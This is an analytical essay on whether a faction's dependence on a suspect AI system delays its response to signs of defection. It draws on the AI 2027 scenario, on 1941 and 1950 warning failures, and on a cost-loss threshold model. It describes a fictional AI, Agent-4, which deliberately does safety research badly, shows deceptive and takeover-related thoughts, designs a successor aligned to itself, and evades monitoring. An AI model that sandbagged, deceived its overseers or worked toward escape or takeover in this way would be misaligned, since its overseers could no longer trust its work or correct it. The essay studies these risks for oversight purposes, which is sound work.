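# Whether dependence on a suspected AI ally stops a faction from acting on signs of its defection

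## What the warning-response gap is

The warning-response gap is the extent to which the response to a warning falls short of what the warning justifies. Researchers in intelligence and conflict prevention use the phrase mostly for governments that heard of a coming attack or massacre and did little about it. The gap could also arise with artificial intelligence (AI). A government, army or company that relies on an AI system against a rival might see signs that the system is working against its user, but keep using it because stopping would help the rival.

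No recorded case contains all of that, but the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) does. In it, an American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese one, DeepCent, to build AI that outdoes humans at everything. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. About 300,000 copies of it have sped up the company's progress on algorithms roughly fiftyfold. Agent-4 also handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and plays a large part in running the company day to day.

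Then Agent-3, the older model that monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety research tasks. Noise should make them worse, so this suggests Agent-4 may have been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of the model's internal activity also keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and the probes do raise false alarms. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and bring back Agent-3 to design a more transparent successor, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

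After a leak to the press, the question goes to an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. Some researchers argue that the whole project now depends on a system that may be working against it. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would lose America's lead.

The story branches here, and in the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the document that sets out how its systems should behave and retrains Agent-4 a little. The warning signs go away, but the problem remains. Agent-4 carries on more carefully and designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. The company ignores the safety team's later memos, as it did the earlier ones. By the end of the year, humans have probably had their last chance to stay in control.

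The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, also published a "slowdown" ending in which the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Even then, OpenBrain doesn't switch Agent-4 off at once. It first locks the shared memory that lets the copies coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions isolated copies until their accounts contradict each other. It then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models. Replacing Agent-4 cuts the research speedup from seventyfold to twentyfold, and by December the American lead is gone.

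A vote in a story is evidence only of what its writers find plausible. The web edition, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, describes its story as "one of many possible futures", and its writers explain that they wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown because they also wanted a more hopeful ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4. A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), departs from the ending in which OpenBrain discovers the problem and shuts Agent-4 down. The team has since turned to recommendations, and Rodriguez and Cox describe its new scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which the United States and China strike a verified deal. Axios' *First look* (2026) also reported the team's call for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries. Such a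 deal would remove the close rival, which is the main argument for keeping Agent-4 running.

### Factions, AI allies and fallbacks

*AI 2027* is still useful because it includes every part of the problem and gives numbers for some of them. A *faction* is a human group, such as a state, army, company or coalition, that is in conflict with a rival. In the story, OpenBrain and the US government form one faction. An *AI ally* is an AI system that does important work for a faction against the faction's rival and may have aims of its own. "Ally" does not imply loyalty here, since states also have allies they distrust.

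*Defection* is action by an ally against the faction it serves. It can be sabotage, seizure of control, escape or help to the rival. Agent-4's half-hearted safety research is sabotage. In August, the intelligence agencies in the story plan for a rogue AI, and they worry mainly that a system might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection.

*Dependence* is how much a faction would lose if the ally's help stopped and nothing replaced it. A *fallback* is another means of doing the ally's work that is ready to use, and its quality is the share of that work it can replace. The fallback determines how much of the loss remains. A faction can have both high dependence and a good fallback, just as a hospital can depend heavily on the electricity grid and also have good generators.

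Agent-3 is OpenBrain's fallback. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain's AI systems were speeding up its algorithmic research 25-fold in August, before Agent-4 arrived, while DeepCent's systems were providing a tenfold speedup. Agent-4 raised OpenBrain's figure to about 50. By that crude measure, Agent-3 can do roughly half of Agent-4's work, and if OpenBrain had gone back to Agent-3, it would still have been moving faster than DeepCent had been in August. This comparison makes the fallback look better than it is, since Agent-3 would have been working on a safer system instead of a stronger one, and DeepCent would have kept improving. OpenBrain does lose its lead in the slowdown ending. But the objection that its leadership finds so hard to answer in September applies to a unilateral pause, and the safety team had asked for something milder.

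### Why people miss or postpone a warning

A *warning* is evidence, usually ambiguous, that reaches decision-makers and raises the probability of a threat. Proctor (2024), writing on warning for US intelligence, emphasizes communication, since intelligence services warn to prompt and enable an informed response. On either view, a suspicious test result in a researcher's notebook becomes a warning only when it reaches someone who can act on it.

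Such ambiguity is normal. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article published by the US Army War College, begins with a planning session at which American officers tried to define an unmistakable sign of impending war. They argued for more than ninety minutes and ended further apart than they started. A committee looking at noise tests on a new kind of AI has much less experience to draw on than those officers, who shared a profession and had centuries of wars to learn from.

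The classic account of what happens next is George and Holl's 1997 report for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. In their account, whether people detect a signal depends partly on how strong it is against the background noise, the irrelevant or misleading information that arrives with it. It also depends on what they expect, because people more readily notice what they are already looking for, and on what they stand to gain or lose by recognising the signal.

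That last factor means the problem is not only about information. Anyone who admits that a warning is serious then has to decide what to do about it, and if every available action is painful, they have a reason not to admit it. Two officials with the same file and the same expectations may therefore read it differently because one of them would have to bear the consequences of acting on it.

All three affect OpenBrain. The probes' false alarms are noise. Expectations lean towards trust because most insiders had assumed that the previous model had absorbed its rules properly, having seen no specific evidence that it hadn't. And if OpenBrain recognised the signal, it would lose months of progress while its rival is two months behind.

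George and Holl also point to a conflict over timing. Warning is most useful early, when there is still room to act, but that is also when the evidence is thinnest. Leaders, who prefer to put off hard choices, can therefore always make a respectable argument for waiting. In *Warning Without Response*, the NYU Center on International Cooperation finds the same problem in conflict prevention today, where even robust early-warning systems rarely lead to timely political action.

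Leaders also have personal reasons to wait. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that a policymaker who acts on a false warning faces consequences that everybody can see and trace to him, whereas the consequences of ignoring a true one are spread across predecessors, colleagues and the institution. This is an opinion piece and offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. Even when a leader acts on a true warning and the action works, nothing bad happens, so the warning looks like a false alarm. A chief executive who suspended Agent-4 in time might therefore have to defend giving up the lead for the rest of his career.

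### Failing to warn and failing to act

Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, who edited a 2024 collection of sixteen warning cases, sort the failures into two types, as Proctor (2025) explains in a review of the book, *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service doesn't detect the threat or doesn't communicate it. In a Type B failure, policymakers receive the warning and don't act on it. Only Type B concerns the warning-response gap. If nobody had run the noise test on Agent-4, OpenBrain would have suffered a Type A failure, and without a warning, its dependence on Agent-4 could not have stopped it from acting on one.

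Type B is broad, so it helps to ask where the response broke down. Leaders may not believe the warning, as in the famous case of Stalin in 1941. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) describes a more recent case, in which the French and German governments doubted American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, in good part because they remembered the intelligence on Iraq two decades before. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland.

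Leaders may also take a warning seriously and still decide against acting. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, as Ikani recounts, Israeli decision-makers received warning but were reluctant to mobilise, because mobilisation would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. (Disbelief played a part that October too. Real cases seldom break down in only one place.)

They may also decide to act but fail to do so in time. Ikani draws on the political scientist James Wirtz, who observed that warnings bring diminishing returns after a certain point, because defences take time to mobilise. With an AI ally, the corresponding delay is the *execution lag*, the time between a decision to stop using a system and the end of its use. OpenBrain could have trouble with this step, because Agent-4 looks after the company's cybersecurity. But having the means to shut a system down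 doesn't settle whether to do it. In August, officials in the story agree to have an emergency shutdown system for datacentres where anything suspicious turns up. By October, plenty of suspicious evidence has turned up, but the decision still goes to a vote.

Better evidence may persuade a leader who doubts the warning without helping one who believes it but can't face the consequences of acting. A faster way to shut the AI off helps neither leader. So evidence that dependence slows one of these stages doesn't by itself show that it slows the others.

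### How much of a failure

Ikani mainly argues that "success" and "failure" are too coarse as categories. She grades a warning process on three dimensions: whether the analysis was accurate and timely, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether those people were receptive to it. Each dimension has five levels: full success, near success, a moderate mix, significant failure and complete failure. A process can do well on one dimension and badly on another, as OpenBrain's does in the race ending. The researchers are right, though not certain, and their case reaches the committee, but only limited action follows, under competing interests. On Ikani's scale, this is a significant failure on the third, political dimension alone.

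A warning can fully succeed in her sense even if the outcome is bad. She counts the American warnings about Ukraine as a success in Washington because they were accurate and the Biden administration accepted them, although Russia still invaded. Leaders can also be receptive to a warning and still dismiss it, provided they do so on its substance. Her definition guards against judging by hindsight, which is an easy mistake to make with *AI 2027*. The reader knows that Agent-4 is guilty and the committee doesn't, so the six who vote to continue look like fools. To find a gap, one has to judge them on what they knew in October.

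Inaction alone doesn't prove a warning-response gap. The right response to a warning depends on how strong the evidence is and how much the faction would lose by acting. The *action threshold* is the probability of defection above which the faction can expect to lose less by cutting off the ally than by keeping it. Below that threshold, keeping the ally may be the right response. A faction that cuts off a faithful system on weak evidence makes the opposite mistake.

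Ikani's scale lists having no policy options among the marks of complete failure. The warning-response gap differs on this point, which matters for AI allies. If a faction has no better option than keeping its ally, then keeping it is the justified response and there is no gap, however badly things end. A missing fallback can therefore do harm without widening the gap, by leaving leaders with no good choice. It widens the gap only if leaders also pass up steps that were worth taking.

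A faction can usually make a *graded response*, a step short of fully removing the AI, such as narrowing its permissions, checking it more closely or pausing it temporarily. Locking Agent-4's shared memory was one such step. It disrupted OpenBrain's work far less than a shutdown would have, and it produced the evidence that later justified one. The quick fixes in the race ending also stopped short of full removal, but they mostly removed the symptoms, so the committee faced the same threat with less evidence than before.

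### Two claims to test

The first claim is that dependence widens the gap. Suppose two factions have equally strong evidence against their AI allies, but one would lose far more if it stopped using its ally. If the claim is right, that faction will fall further short of the response justified by its evidence and potential losses. Showing that dependent factions act less often isn't enough to support the claim, because factions with more to lose should require more evidence before a full cut-off. Stronger support would be, for example, leaders discounting good evidence because of what it implies, or refusing even easy checks.

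Dependence could also have the opposite effect. A faction that relies on a single AI system has more to fear if that system defects, so it may watch the system more closely.

The second claim is that, at a given level of dependence, having no fallback widens the gap further. This could be false even if dependence does widen the gap. Suppose leaders who rely heavily on an AI ally delay just as long whether or not a decent replacement is ready. Then building replacements would make cutting off the ally less harmful, but leaders would be no quicker to see that they need to do it. Testing the claim requires cases with similar dependence but different fallbacks, which are much harder to find than cases of leaders who ignored a warning.

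## How far cost explains inaction before Barbarossa and Pearl Harbor

Dependence on an ally makes it costly to act on a warning about that ally. So it helps to know first whether cost of any kind has stopped leaders from acting on warnings. In the two most famous cases, both from 1941, the victims had received warnings. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June, in an operation code-named Barbarossa, and Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii, on 7 December.

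Almost every precaution has drawbacks, so their presence is weak evidence that they caused a failure to act. The evidence would be better if a leader took the warning seriously and refused a measure because of its drawbacks. If people who faced the same drawbacks read the same warning differently, that would count against the explanation. Failure to take an easy precaution is harder to interpret. The difficulty of the step itself can't be the reason, but a leader might skip an easy check because he dreads the result or is sure there is nothing to find.

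### What Stalin was told

In 1940 and 1941, Stalin received 87 separate, credible warnings of the German invasion, by one count given in Steury's (2006) review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*. Murphy, a retired CIA officer, worked from published collections of Soviet documents and found reports of the German build-up from all over Europe and even Japan.

The count makes the picture look clearer than it was. Steury thinks Murphy accepts too many of the reports as warnings, since German troop movements in July 1940, for example, need not have had anything to do with an invasion. Churchill and Roosevelt both tried to alert Stalin, who had no particular reason to trust either of them. The Germans also supplied innocent explanations. Murphy reprints two letters in which Hitler tells Stalin that the troops are moving east to escape British bombing and to hide preparations for invading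 Britain. (Steury allows that some people may question whether the letters are genuine.)

Stalin also had reasons not to mobilise. His purges had gutted the officer corps, and the army was badly equipped and supplied. According to the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, as summarised by Steury, Stalin saw the peace after his 1939 pact with Hitler as a chance to rebuild the army while Germany was busy in the west. A visible mobilisation might have ended that peace early. Soviet forces therefore let German aircraft fly reconnaissance deep into Soviet territory and German troops cross the border to gather intelligence.

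Those flights are the best evidence for the cost explanation in this case. Shooting down a spy plane doesn't require a general mobilisation, and the main argument against it was that it might provoke Germany. But that cost matters only if the other side hasn't yet decided to attack. *Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982), a comparative study of mid-century surprise attacks, finds that Stalin thought he could avert the invasion by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures. If Hitler had already decided to invade, most of this cost disappeared. Acting therefore looked too risky partly because Stalin didn't believe the invasion was already decided, so cost can't fully explain his disbelief.

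### Who depended on whom

Germany was the Soviet Union's treaty partner and a large trading partner, but dependence on that trade doesn't explain Soviet inaction before Barbarossa very well, because Germany, fighting a war under blockade, needed the trade more urgently. Under a commercial agreement of February 1940, the Soviet Union sent Germany grain, oil and metal ores, and let rubber from East Asia cross its territory, all of which helped Germany get round the British blockade. In return, Germany supplied machinery and military equipment that the Soviets wanted. Soviet deliveries continued right up to the invasion.

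Stalin relied on Germany not to attack him yet, which differs from relying on an ally's work. Germany wasn't defending the Soviet Union against anybody, so taking precautions would have lost Stalin only time, and only if they had led Germany to attack sooner.

Germany depended more on Soviet materials than the Soviet Union did on German ones, yet Germany broke the pact. Hitler wasn't responding to a warning, so the case doesn't test the gap between warning and response, but it does show that a state can attack a supplier it needs. He expected to seize Soviet farmland instead of buying its grain. A company that shuts down its best AI system can't do the same, because it loses the work the system was doing.

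### Roberts against Bar-Joseph

Historians disagree about why Stalin acted so late, and even about how little he did. In their 2017 book *Intelligence Success and Failure*, Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott traced the failure to his personality, citing his extreme paranoia, his identification with Hitler, and a strong need for cognitive closure (a craving for certainty and a dislike of ambiguity).

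Roberts (2018), in *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*, objects that Stalin's inaction can be explained without a psychological disorder. The intelligence was contradictory and often of doubtful origin, and earlier predictions of an attack had proved wrong. German deception had persuaded the Soviet leadership that Hitler would finish off Britain first and would issue an ultimatum before any attack in the east. Stalin calculated that Hitler would not risk a war on two fronts, a judgement Roberts calls catastrophically wrong but perfectly rational.

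He also disputes that Stalin was paralysed. Stalin authorised many measures to strengthen the western military districts, and a directive of 21 June warned that a surprise attack was possible on the 22nd or 23rd. Bar-Joseph (2018), in *Response to Geoffrey Roberts, Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*, regards those last steps as minimal and says Stalin turned down almost every request to raise the army's state of alert in the preceding weeks. The two accounts may be compatible, since Stalin could have been strengthening his forces for a war in 1942 while refusing to put them on alert for one in June 1941.

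Roberts offers an unusual cost explanation, in which Stalin expected to lose little by waiting. He thinks Stalin discounted the importance of the reports more than he disbelieved them, because he thought the Soviet Union could withstand an attack even if he got the date wrong. Soviet plans assumed that the frontier defences would hold the Germans up and that the Red Army would then launch huge counter-offensives. Roberts writes that delay was a gamble "at not a very high price, or so Stalin thought". If Roberts is right, Stalin's main error was to underestimate the damage that doing nothing could cause.

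Stalin's confidence in the army does not fit easily with the idea that he was playing for time because it was weak. A leader can believe that his army is good enough to stop an invasion but not yet good enough for the war he would like to fight, and Roberts says the generals were just as confident. Still, the more we explain the waiting by the army's weakness, the harder it is to see how waiting could have seemed low-risk.

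Bar-Joseph answers by comparing Stalin with his generals. Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, and Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar, also wanted to put off the war until 1942, but from May onwards they asked for measures to meet the threat. If they had the same interest in delay and still reached different conclusions, that interest can't be all that misled Stalin.

This is a good argument, though Stalin and his generals may not have had the same things at stake. The generals would have to fight with the front in whatever state it was in when Germany attacked, while the policy of peace with Germany was Stalin's own. George and Holl argue that people read a signal partly by what they stand to lose from recognising it, which would predict some difference between Stalin and the generals. Bar-Joseph also asks how fear of a British trick could explain why Stalin dismissed nearly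 four million enemy soldiers deploying along the border, or why he ordered his forces not to shoot down the reconnaissance planes. He is right that it can't, but fear of provoking Germany explains the order about the planes quite well.

Stalin's subordinates also had their own safety to consider. General Golikov, who headed Soviet military intelligence, admitted in 1965 that he had distorted reports because he was afraid of Stalin. His predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. According to Roberts, unwelcome reports still reached Stalin, who scrawled an obscenity on one of them. Fear probably softened the warnings more than it blocked them, which complicates any account in which Stalin alone weighed the evidence against the risks of acting on it.

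The personality theory also has problems. In a roundtable on the book, *Intelligence Success and Failure* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018), Joshua Rovner points out that a paranoid Stalin should have suspected Hitler too. Bar-Joseph and McDermott need a second psychological mechanism to explain why he didn't, and a third to explain why he used intelligence well in autumn 1941, when he accepted reports that Japan would not attack Siberia and moved troops west to defend Moscow.

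Cost may explain the contrast with fewer extra assumptions than Stalin's character does. In June he doubted the accurate reports, which were the ones he least wanted to be true, but in the autumn he believed an accurate report that freed troops he badly needed. This explanation is only a conjecture, and one leader's behavior doesn't prove much.

### Pearl Harbor

The classic explanation of Pearl Harbor has little to do with cost. Roberta Wohlstetter argues in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that the warning signs were scattered among several government agencies and that nobody at the centre had put them together. Some were lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed others, and secrecy rules kept still others from the people who needed them.

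Washington sent its most direct warning on 27 November 1941. The Navy told its commanders, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning," and said it expected an aggressive Japanese move within days. The dispatch, which OLLI's *Pearl Harbor Warnings* reproduces for an adult-education course, listed the likely targets as the Philippines, Thailand or the Kra Peninsula, and possibly Borneo, but not Hawaii. General Walter Short, who commanded the Army's forces in Hawaii, received a parallel message that hostile action was possible at any moment. It directed him to take whatever measures he thought necessary without alarming civilians or revealing American intentions.

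Short replied within half an hour that he had put his command on alert against sabotage. He had two higher alert levels, one for air and naval bombardment and one for invasion. *The Pearl Harbor Attack*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, records his answer when investigators first asked why he hadn't used them. He said that he feared sabotage most, that he had no information about an attack from outside, and that either higher alert would have made orderly training impossible.

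Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, made a similar choice about equipment. The Navy had about fifty long-range patrol planes in Hawaii, and Kimmel decided to get them ready for war instead of using them up on ocean searches he thought would be partial and ineffective. Only three of the Navy's Oahu-based patrol planes were in the air when the Japanese arrived. Short also couldn't put many of his anti-aircraft guns in their field positions without protests from powerful civilian interests, and all his available trained crews for the B-17 heavy bomber were ferrying aircraft to the Philippines.

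Kimmel and Short both cited real costs, but they weighed them against a danger they thought barely existed. On the morning of 27 November, Kimmel asked his war plans officer what the chances were of a surprise raid on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, and the officer answered, "none." Nobody from the Navy challenged him, and Short saw no reason to. When an attack seems that unlikely, almost any cost is enough to rule out a precaution.

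Short's record also counts against the cost explanation. In July 1941, he ordered a full alert after a milder warning, which explicitly stated that immediate Japanese military action was not expected. His chief of staff told the local press that the troops were going on a ten-day manoeuvre, and Short called off the alert after several days. He therefore knew what a full alert involved and how to order one without alarming anybody. An open-ended alert would have disrupted training more than this brief one did, but he could have ordered another brief one. The more obvious change between July and November is that officials in Washington and Hawaii had largely stopped thinking about an air raid and started worrying about saboteurs.

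The Army and Navy boards that investigated the Pearl Harbor attack also concluded that nobody in authority in Hawaii appreciated the danger, and that the commanders were preoccupied with training as a result. If cost had been the main cause, we would expect the commanders to have underrated the danger because they wanted to go on training. The boards were judging in hindsight, and Short, whose career was at stake, had good reason to stress what nobody had told him. Even so, nothing in the record suggests that either commander feared a raid and suppressed the thought.

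Short did take one easy precaution against a raid. He had the new radar sets operate from four to seven each morning, when a carrier strike was most likely. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* recounts that at 7:02 on 7 December the operators reported a large group of approaching aircraft, and the lieutenant on duty told them to disregard it because he took the planes for American B-17s. His guess was reasonable, since B-17s had been coming in from California for weeks, but it was wrong. Calling the planes would have used no fuel or training time, so the need to save either doesn't explain his inaction.

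Kimmel and Short may still have responded badly. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, models the choice between raising the alarm and waiting for more evidence. The right choice depends partly on how bad each outcome would be. A small chance of losing the Pacific Fleet could justify a week of missed training. Waiting for near-certainty is a common failing, and it can do great harm even when acting would require little sacrifice. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book that surprise includes people's inability "to rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

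### Korea in autumn 1950

Nine years later, American leaders faced a warning that they had much more to lose by believing. North Korea had invaded the South in June 1950, and by the end of September United Nations forces under General Douglas MacArthur had driven it back. The next step was to cross the 38th Parallel into the North and reunify the country. *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* (Cohen, 1988) shows that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's senior military officers, allowed MacArthur to cross only if neither the Soviets nor the Chinese had sent major forces into North Korea or clearly threatened to.

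So anyone who accepted that China was entering the Korean War would have undermined the case for the advance. The Secretary of Defense blurred the condition by telling MacArthur to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically". Believing the warning before Pearl Harbor would have meant a few weeks of poor training, whereas in Korea it might have meant giving up a victory that seemed close.

The evidence of Chinese intervention was good. MacArthur's intelligence staff estimated that China's regular forces in Manchuria, across the border from Korea, had grown from 116,000 in July to at least 415,000 by early November. Chinese troops attacked in Korea from 25 October, inflicted heavy losses on several South Korean regiments and an American one, and then broke off the attack. The Eighth Army, the main American force, captured nearly a hundred Chinese soldiers. Cohen finds that the analysts had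 enough data to make an accurate assessment possible, but not so much that it confused them. Wohlstetter's explanation, noise, is therefore weaker here than for Pearl Harbor.

On 25 November, MacArthur's headquarters still estimated that only 70,000 Chinese troops were in Korea, when there were about 300,000. The Chinese launched large attacks during the UN forces' final offensive, and the UN forces retreated some 200 miles over the next two months.

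Charles Willoughby, MacArthur's intelligence chief, had an explanation for each new piece of evidence. When the army captured Chinese soldiers, he insisted that they were North Koreans. When Chinese units were obviously in the country, he said they were only volunteers. Jeffrey Friedman, another of the reviewers in Jervis and colleagues, recounts this as part of Bar-Joseph and McDermott's case against MacArthur's personality. It also looks a lot like defensive avoidance, in which people explain away a decision when every option looks bad. Friedman adds that officials in Washington let MacArthur take excessive risks because they feared the political backlash if they restrained him. The consequences of acting therefore help explain their reluctance too, and it had nothing to do with Willoughby's reading of the evidence.

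Cost does not fully explain this failure. Even before the drive north made the belief convenient, most American officials thought China would not intervene on a large scale unless the communist powers were ready for a third world war. The Chinese also deceived them. Peng Dehuai, the Chinese commander, later explained that his forces had deliberately looked weak to lure the enemy deep into their territory. The best warnings came from Chinese Nationalists in Taiwan, who had an obvious interest in alarming the Americans. MacArthur had just won at the port of Inchon and may have had what Rovner calls "victory fever". Cohen thinks that blaming either MacArthur or Willoughby alone vastly oversimplifies the failure.

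More recent work doesn't settle the matter either. Ovodenko (2007) tests the American reaction against theories of biased assimilation, in which people fit new facts to old beliefs, and theories of risk-taking. The theories don't predict the reaction equally well, and he wants more archival research. In an article summarised by The Korea Society (2021), Jonathan Corrado argues that cognitive bias and political pressure on intelligence made each other worse. That seems the most likely explanation. Leaders already doubted that China would fight, and their policy gave them strong reason to keep doubting it.

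The Americans had also failed to foresee the North Korean invasion that June, when they had no victory to protect. Intelligence on Korea was thin because the country mattered little to American planners, and most analysts were surprised. Surprise can evidently happen without a policy that leaders are reluctant to abandon, but such a policy helps to explain why better evidence in the autumn made so little difference.

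### Why leaders disbelieve

Betts examined these cases alongside Germany's attack on Western Europe and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. He concluded that intelligence services usually warn political leaders, and that surprise attacks succeed because the leaders disbelieve the warnings. This supports the cost explanation only where cost helped cause the disbelief, as it plausibly did in Korea and partly did in Moscow. In Hawaii, the disbelief came mostly from an assumption about Japan.

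The choice of cases also makes it hard to test whether cost explains inaction. Robert Jervis, introducing the roundtable, admits that nearly all studies of intelligence failure, including his own, looked only at failures. Even if acting was costly in every one of them, it may have been just as costly in the cases where leaders acted in time, and then cost would not explain the inaction. Bar-Joseph and McDermott did compare failures with successes, but their successes came after a war had started, when leaders no longer had a peace to preserve. The research lacks a good set of cases in which leaders acted on an uncertain warning before an attack, even though acting was costly.

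Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States relied on its attacker for defence. Better precautions would have left the Soviet Union stronger against Germany (unless they provoked an early attack) and Hawaii stronger against Japan. Cutting off an AI ally, by contrast, may protect a faction from that system but weaken the faction against its human rival. Stalin came closest to this dilemma, but he didn't need the German army to hold back another enemy, and German officers weren't running his air defences while he decided what to do.

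## When cutting off an AI ally is worth the cost

We can't judge whether a leader is right to keep using a suspect ally without knowing the action threshold. Weather forecasters have worked on a similar problem for about a century, and their answer applies to AI allies with a few additions.

### The cost-loss model

Suppose a town council hears that its roads may freeze tonight. It can grit them at a cost $C$, or do nothing and lose $L$ if ice forms. If the probability of ice is $p$, the council loses $pL$ on average by doing nothing, while gritting costs $C$ whether or not ice forms. The council should therefore grit the roads when $p$ is greater than $C/L$.

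Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces this *cost-loss model* back to the early twentieth century and collects ratios that researchers have estimated for real decisions. For winter road-gritting the ratio is 0.125, so the council should send out its lorries when the chance of ice is at least one in eight. For drying raisins it is 0.03. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather-forecasting model, still uses the rule to work out how much a forecast is worth to different users.

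Anyone who follows the rule will take many precautions against things that don't happen. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith apply it to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth 10 dollars, when they run up the hill, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth 200 dollars each. The villagers would be spending 60 dollars to save 600, so the boy should cry wolf when the probability of a wolf reaches 10%. As many as nine in ten of his alarms might then be false, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

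Doctors use a similar threshold. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with a suspicious patch on the lung. A doctor may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it kills quickly, but wants to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. Cutting off an AI ally during a conflict is more like starting chemotherapy than gritting a road.

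The simplest version of the model assumes that the precaution works completely. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) drops that assumption by splitting the loss into a part that action can prevent and a part that it can't. The user bears the second part either way, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the threshold becomes the cost of acting divided by the preventable loss. This matters for AI allies because a system that has been defecting for months may have done much of its damage before anyone cuts it off.

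### The threshold for an AI ally

Let $p$ now be the probability that the ally is defecting or will defect, and $L$ the harm it would do if the faction kept it. Let $r$ be the share of that harm that the faction would suffer even after cutting the ally off, for instance because it has already passed secrets to the rival. Let $D$ be the faction's loss from cutting the ally off.

Keeping the ally costs $pL$ on average. Cutting it off costs $D$ for certain, plus $prL$ for the harm that comes anyway. The faction does better by cutting when

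$$pL > D + prL,$$

which rearranges to

$$p > p^* = \frac{D}{(1-r)L}.$$

This $p^*$ is the action threshold. It is the formula of Zhu and colleagues with different letters, since $(1-r)L$ is the preventable loss.

The cost of cutting has two parts. If the ally's help against the rival is worth $V$, and a fallback can replace a share $f$ of it, the faction loses the remaining $(1-f)V$. It also pays a switching cost $S$ for moving the work to something else. So

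$$D = (1-f)V + S.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the ally's help is worth 40 in arbitrary units, the switching cost is 4, and defection would do 100 in harm, a fifth of which would come even after a cut-off. A faction with no fallback then gives up 44 to prevent a loss of 80, so its threshold for cutting off the ally is 44/80, or 55%. If a fallback can do three quarters of the ally's work, the faction gives up only 14, and the threshold falls to 17.5%.

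How strong a warning has to be depends on how likely defection seemed beforehand. Suppose the faction initially puts the chance of defection at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. To raise that to 55%, or odds of 11 to 9, it needs evidence about 23 times as likely if the ally is defecting as if it is loyal, because evidence multiplies the odds by that ratio. To raise it to 17.5%, a ratio of about four is enough.

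| Share of work the fallback replaces | Share of harm that comes anyway | Cost of cutting | Action threshold | How many times likelier the evidence must be under defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 44 | 55% | 23 |
| Half | 0.2 | 24 | 30% | 8 |
| Three quarters | 0.2 | 14 | 17.5% | 4 |
| None | 0.6 | 44 | 110% | No evidence is enough |
| Three quarters | 0.6 | 14 | 35% | 10 |

If a monitor raises the alarm on 90% of defecting systems and 10% of loyal ones, an alarm is nine times as likely under defection and increases the probability of defection from 5% to 32%. At 32%, the faction with the good fallback should cut off its ally, and the faction with no fallback should keep it. A second alarm would increase the probability to 81%, high enough that both factions should cut off their allies, but only if it were independent of the first. Two alarms from similar probes on the same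 system probably wouldn't be independent.

In the fourth row, 60% of the harm happens even if the faction cuts its ally off, and the threshold is above 100%. Even a faction that knew its ally was defecting would lose less by keeping it than by cutting it off completely, so no warning could justify a full cut-off. With the fallback, the same faction should act once the probability of defection reaches 35%.

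The formula counts the full $D$ whether or not the ally is loyal. This simplification favours keeping the ally, because a system that is secretly doing its job badly gives less help than it seems to. If half the apparent help from a defecting ally were worthless, the threshold for the faction with no fallback would fall from 55% to 44%. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4's deliberately poor work on safety research was a reason both to suspect it and to think OpenBrain had less to lose by suspending it.

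### Why dependence and a missing fallback differ

With the other quantities fixed, a missing fallback always raises the threshold. In the example, every tenth of the ally's work that the fallback can't do adds five percentage points. A good fallback might also reduce $L$, the harm if the ally did defect, which would push the threshold back up. But this effect would have to be very large to matter, since the harm would have to fall from 100 to about 32 before the threshold for the faction with the 75% fallback returned to 55%.

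Dependence on an AI ally can raise both the value of its help and the harm it could do by defecting, so its effect on the decision to cut the ally off isn't simple. An AI that plans all of an army's supply convoys is worth more than one that plans a few, but it could also strand more soldiers. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which is about detecting AI systems that covertly pursue goals their users don't share, warns that such behaviour could be catastrophic in military settings or critical national infrastructure. Users may also come to rely on AI most in those settings.

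If $V$, $S$ and $L$ all double, the threshold does not change. If $V$ and $S$ double and the harm, $L$, triples, the threshold for the faction with no fallback falls from 55% to 37%, so the more dependent faction should act sooner. If the harm grows only by half, the threshold rises to 73%. How the harm compares with the AI's value depends largely on what the AI has access to. A system that does excellent analysis on an isolated computer may be very valuable but able to do little damage, while one that runs the faction's cybersecurity can do enormous damage even if a less capable program could replace it.

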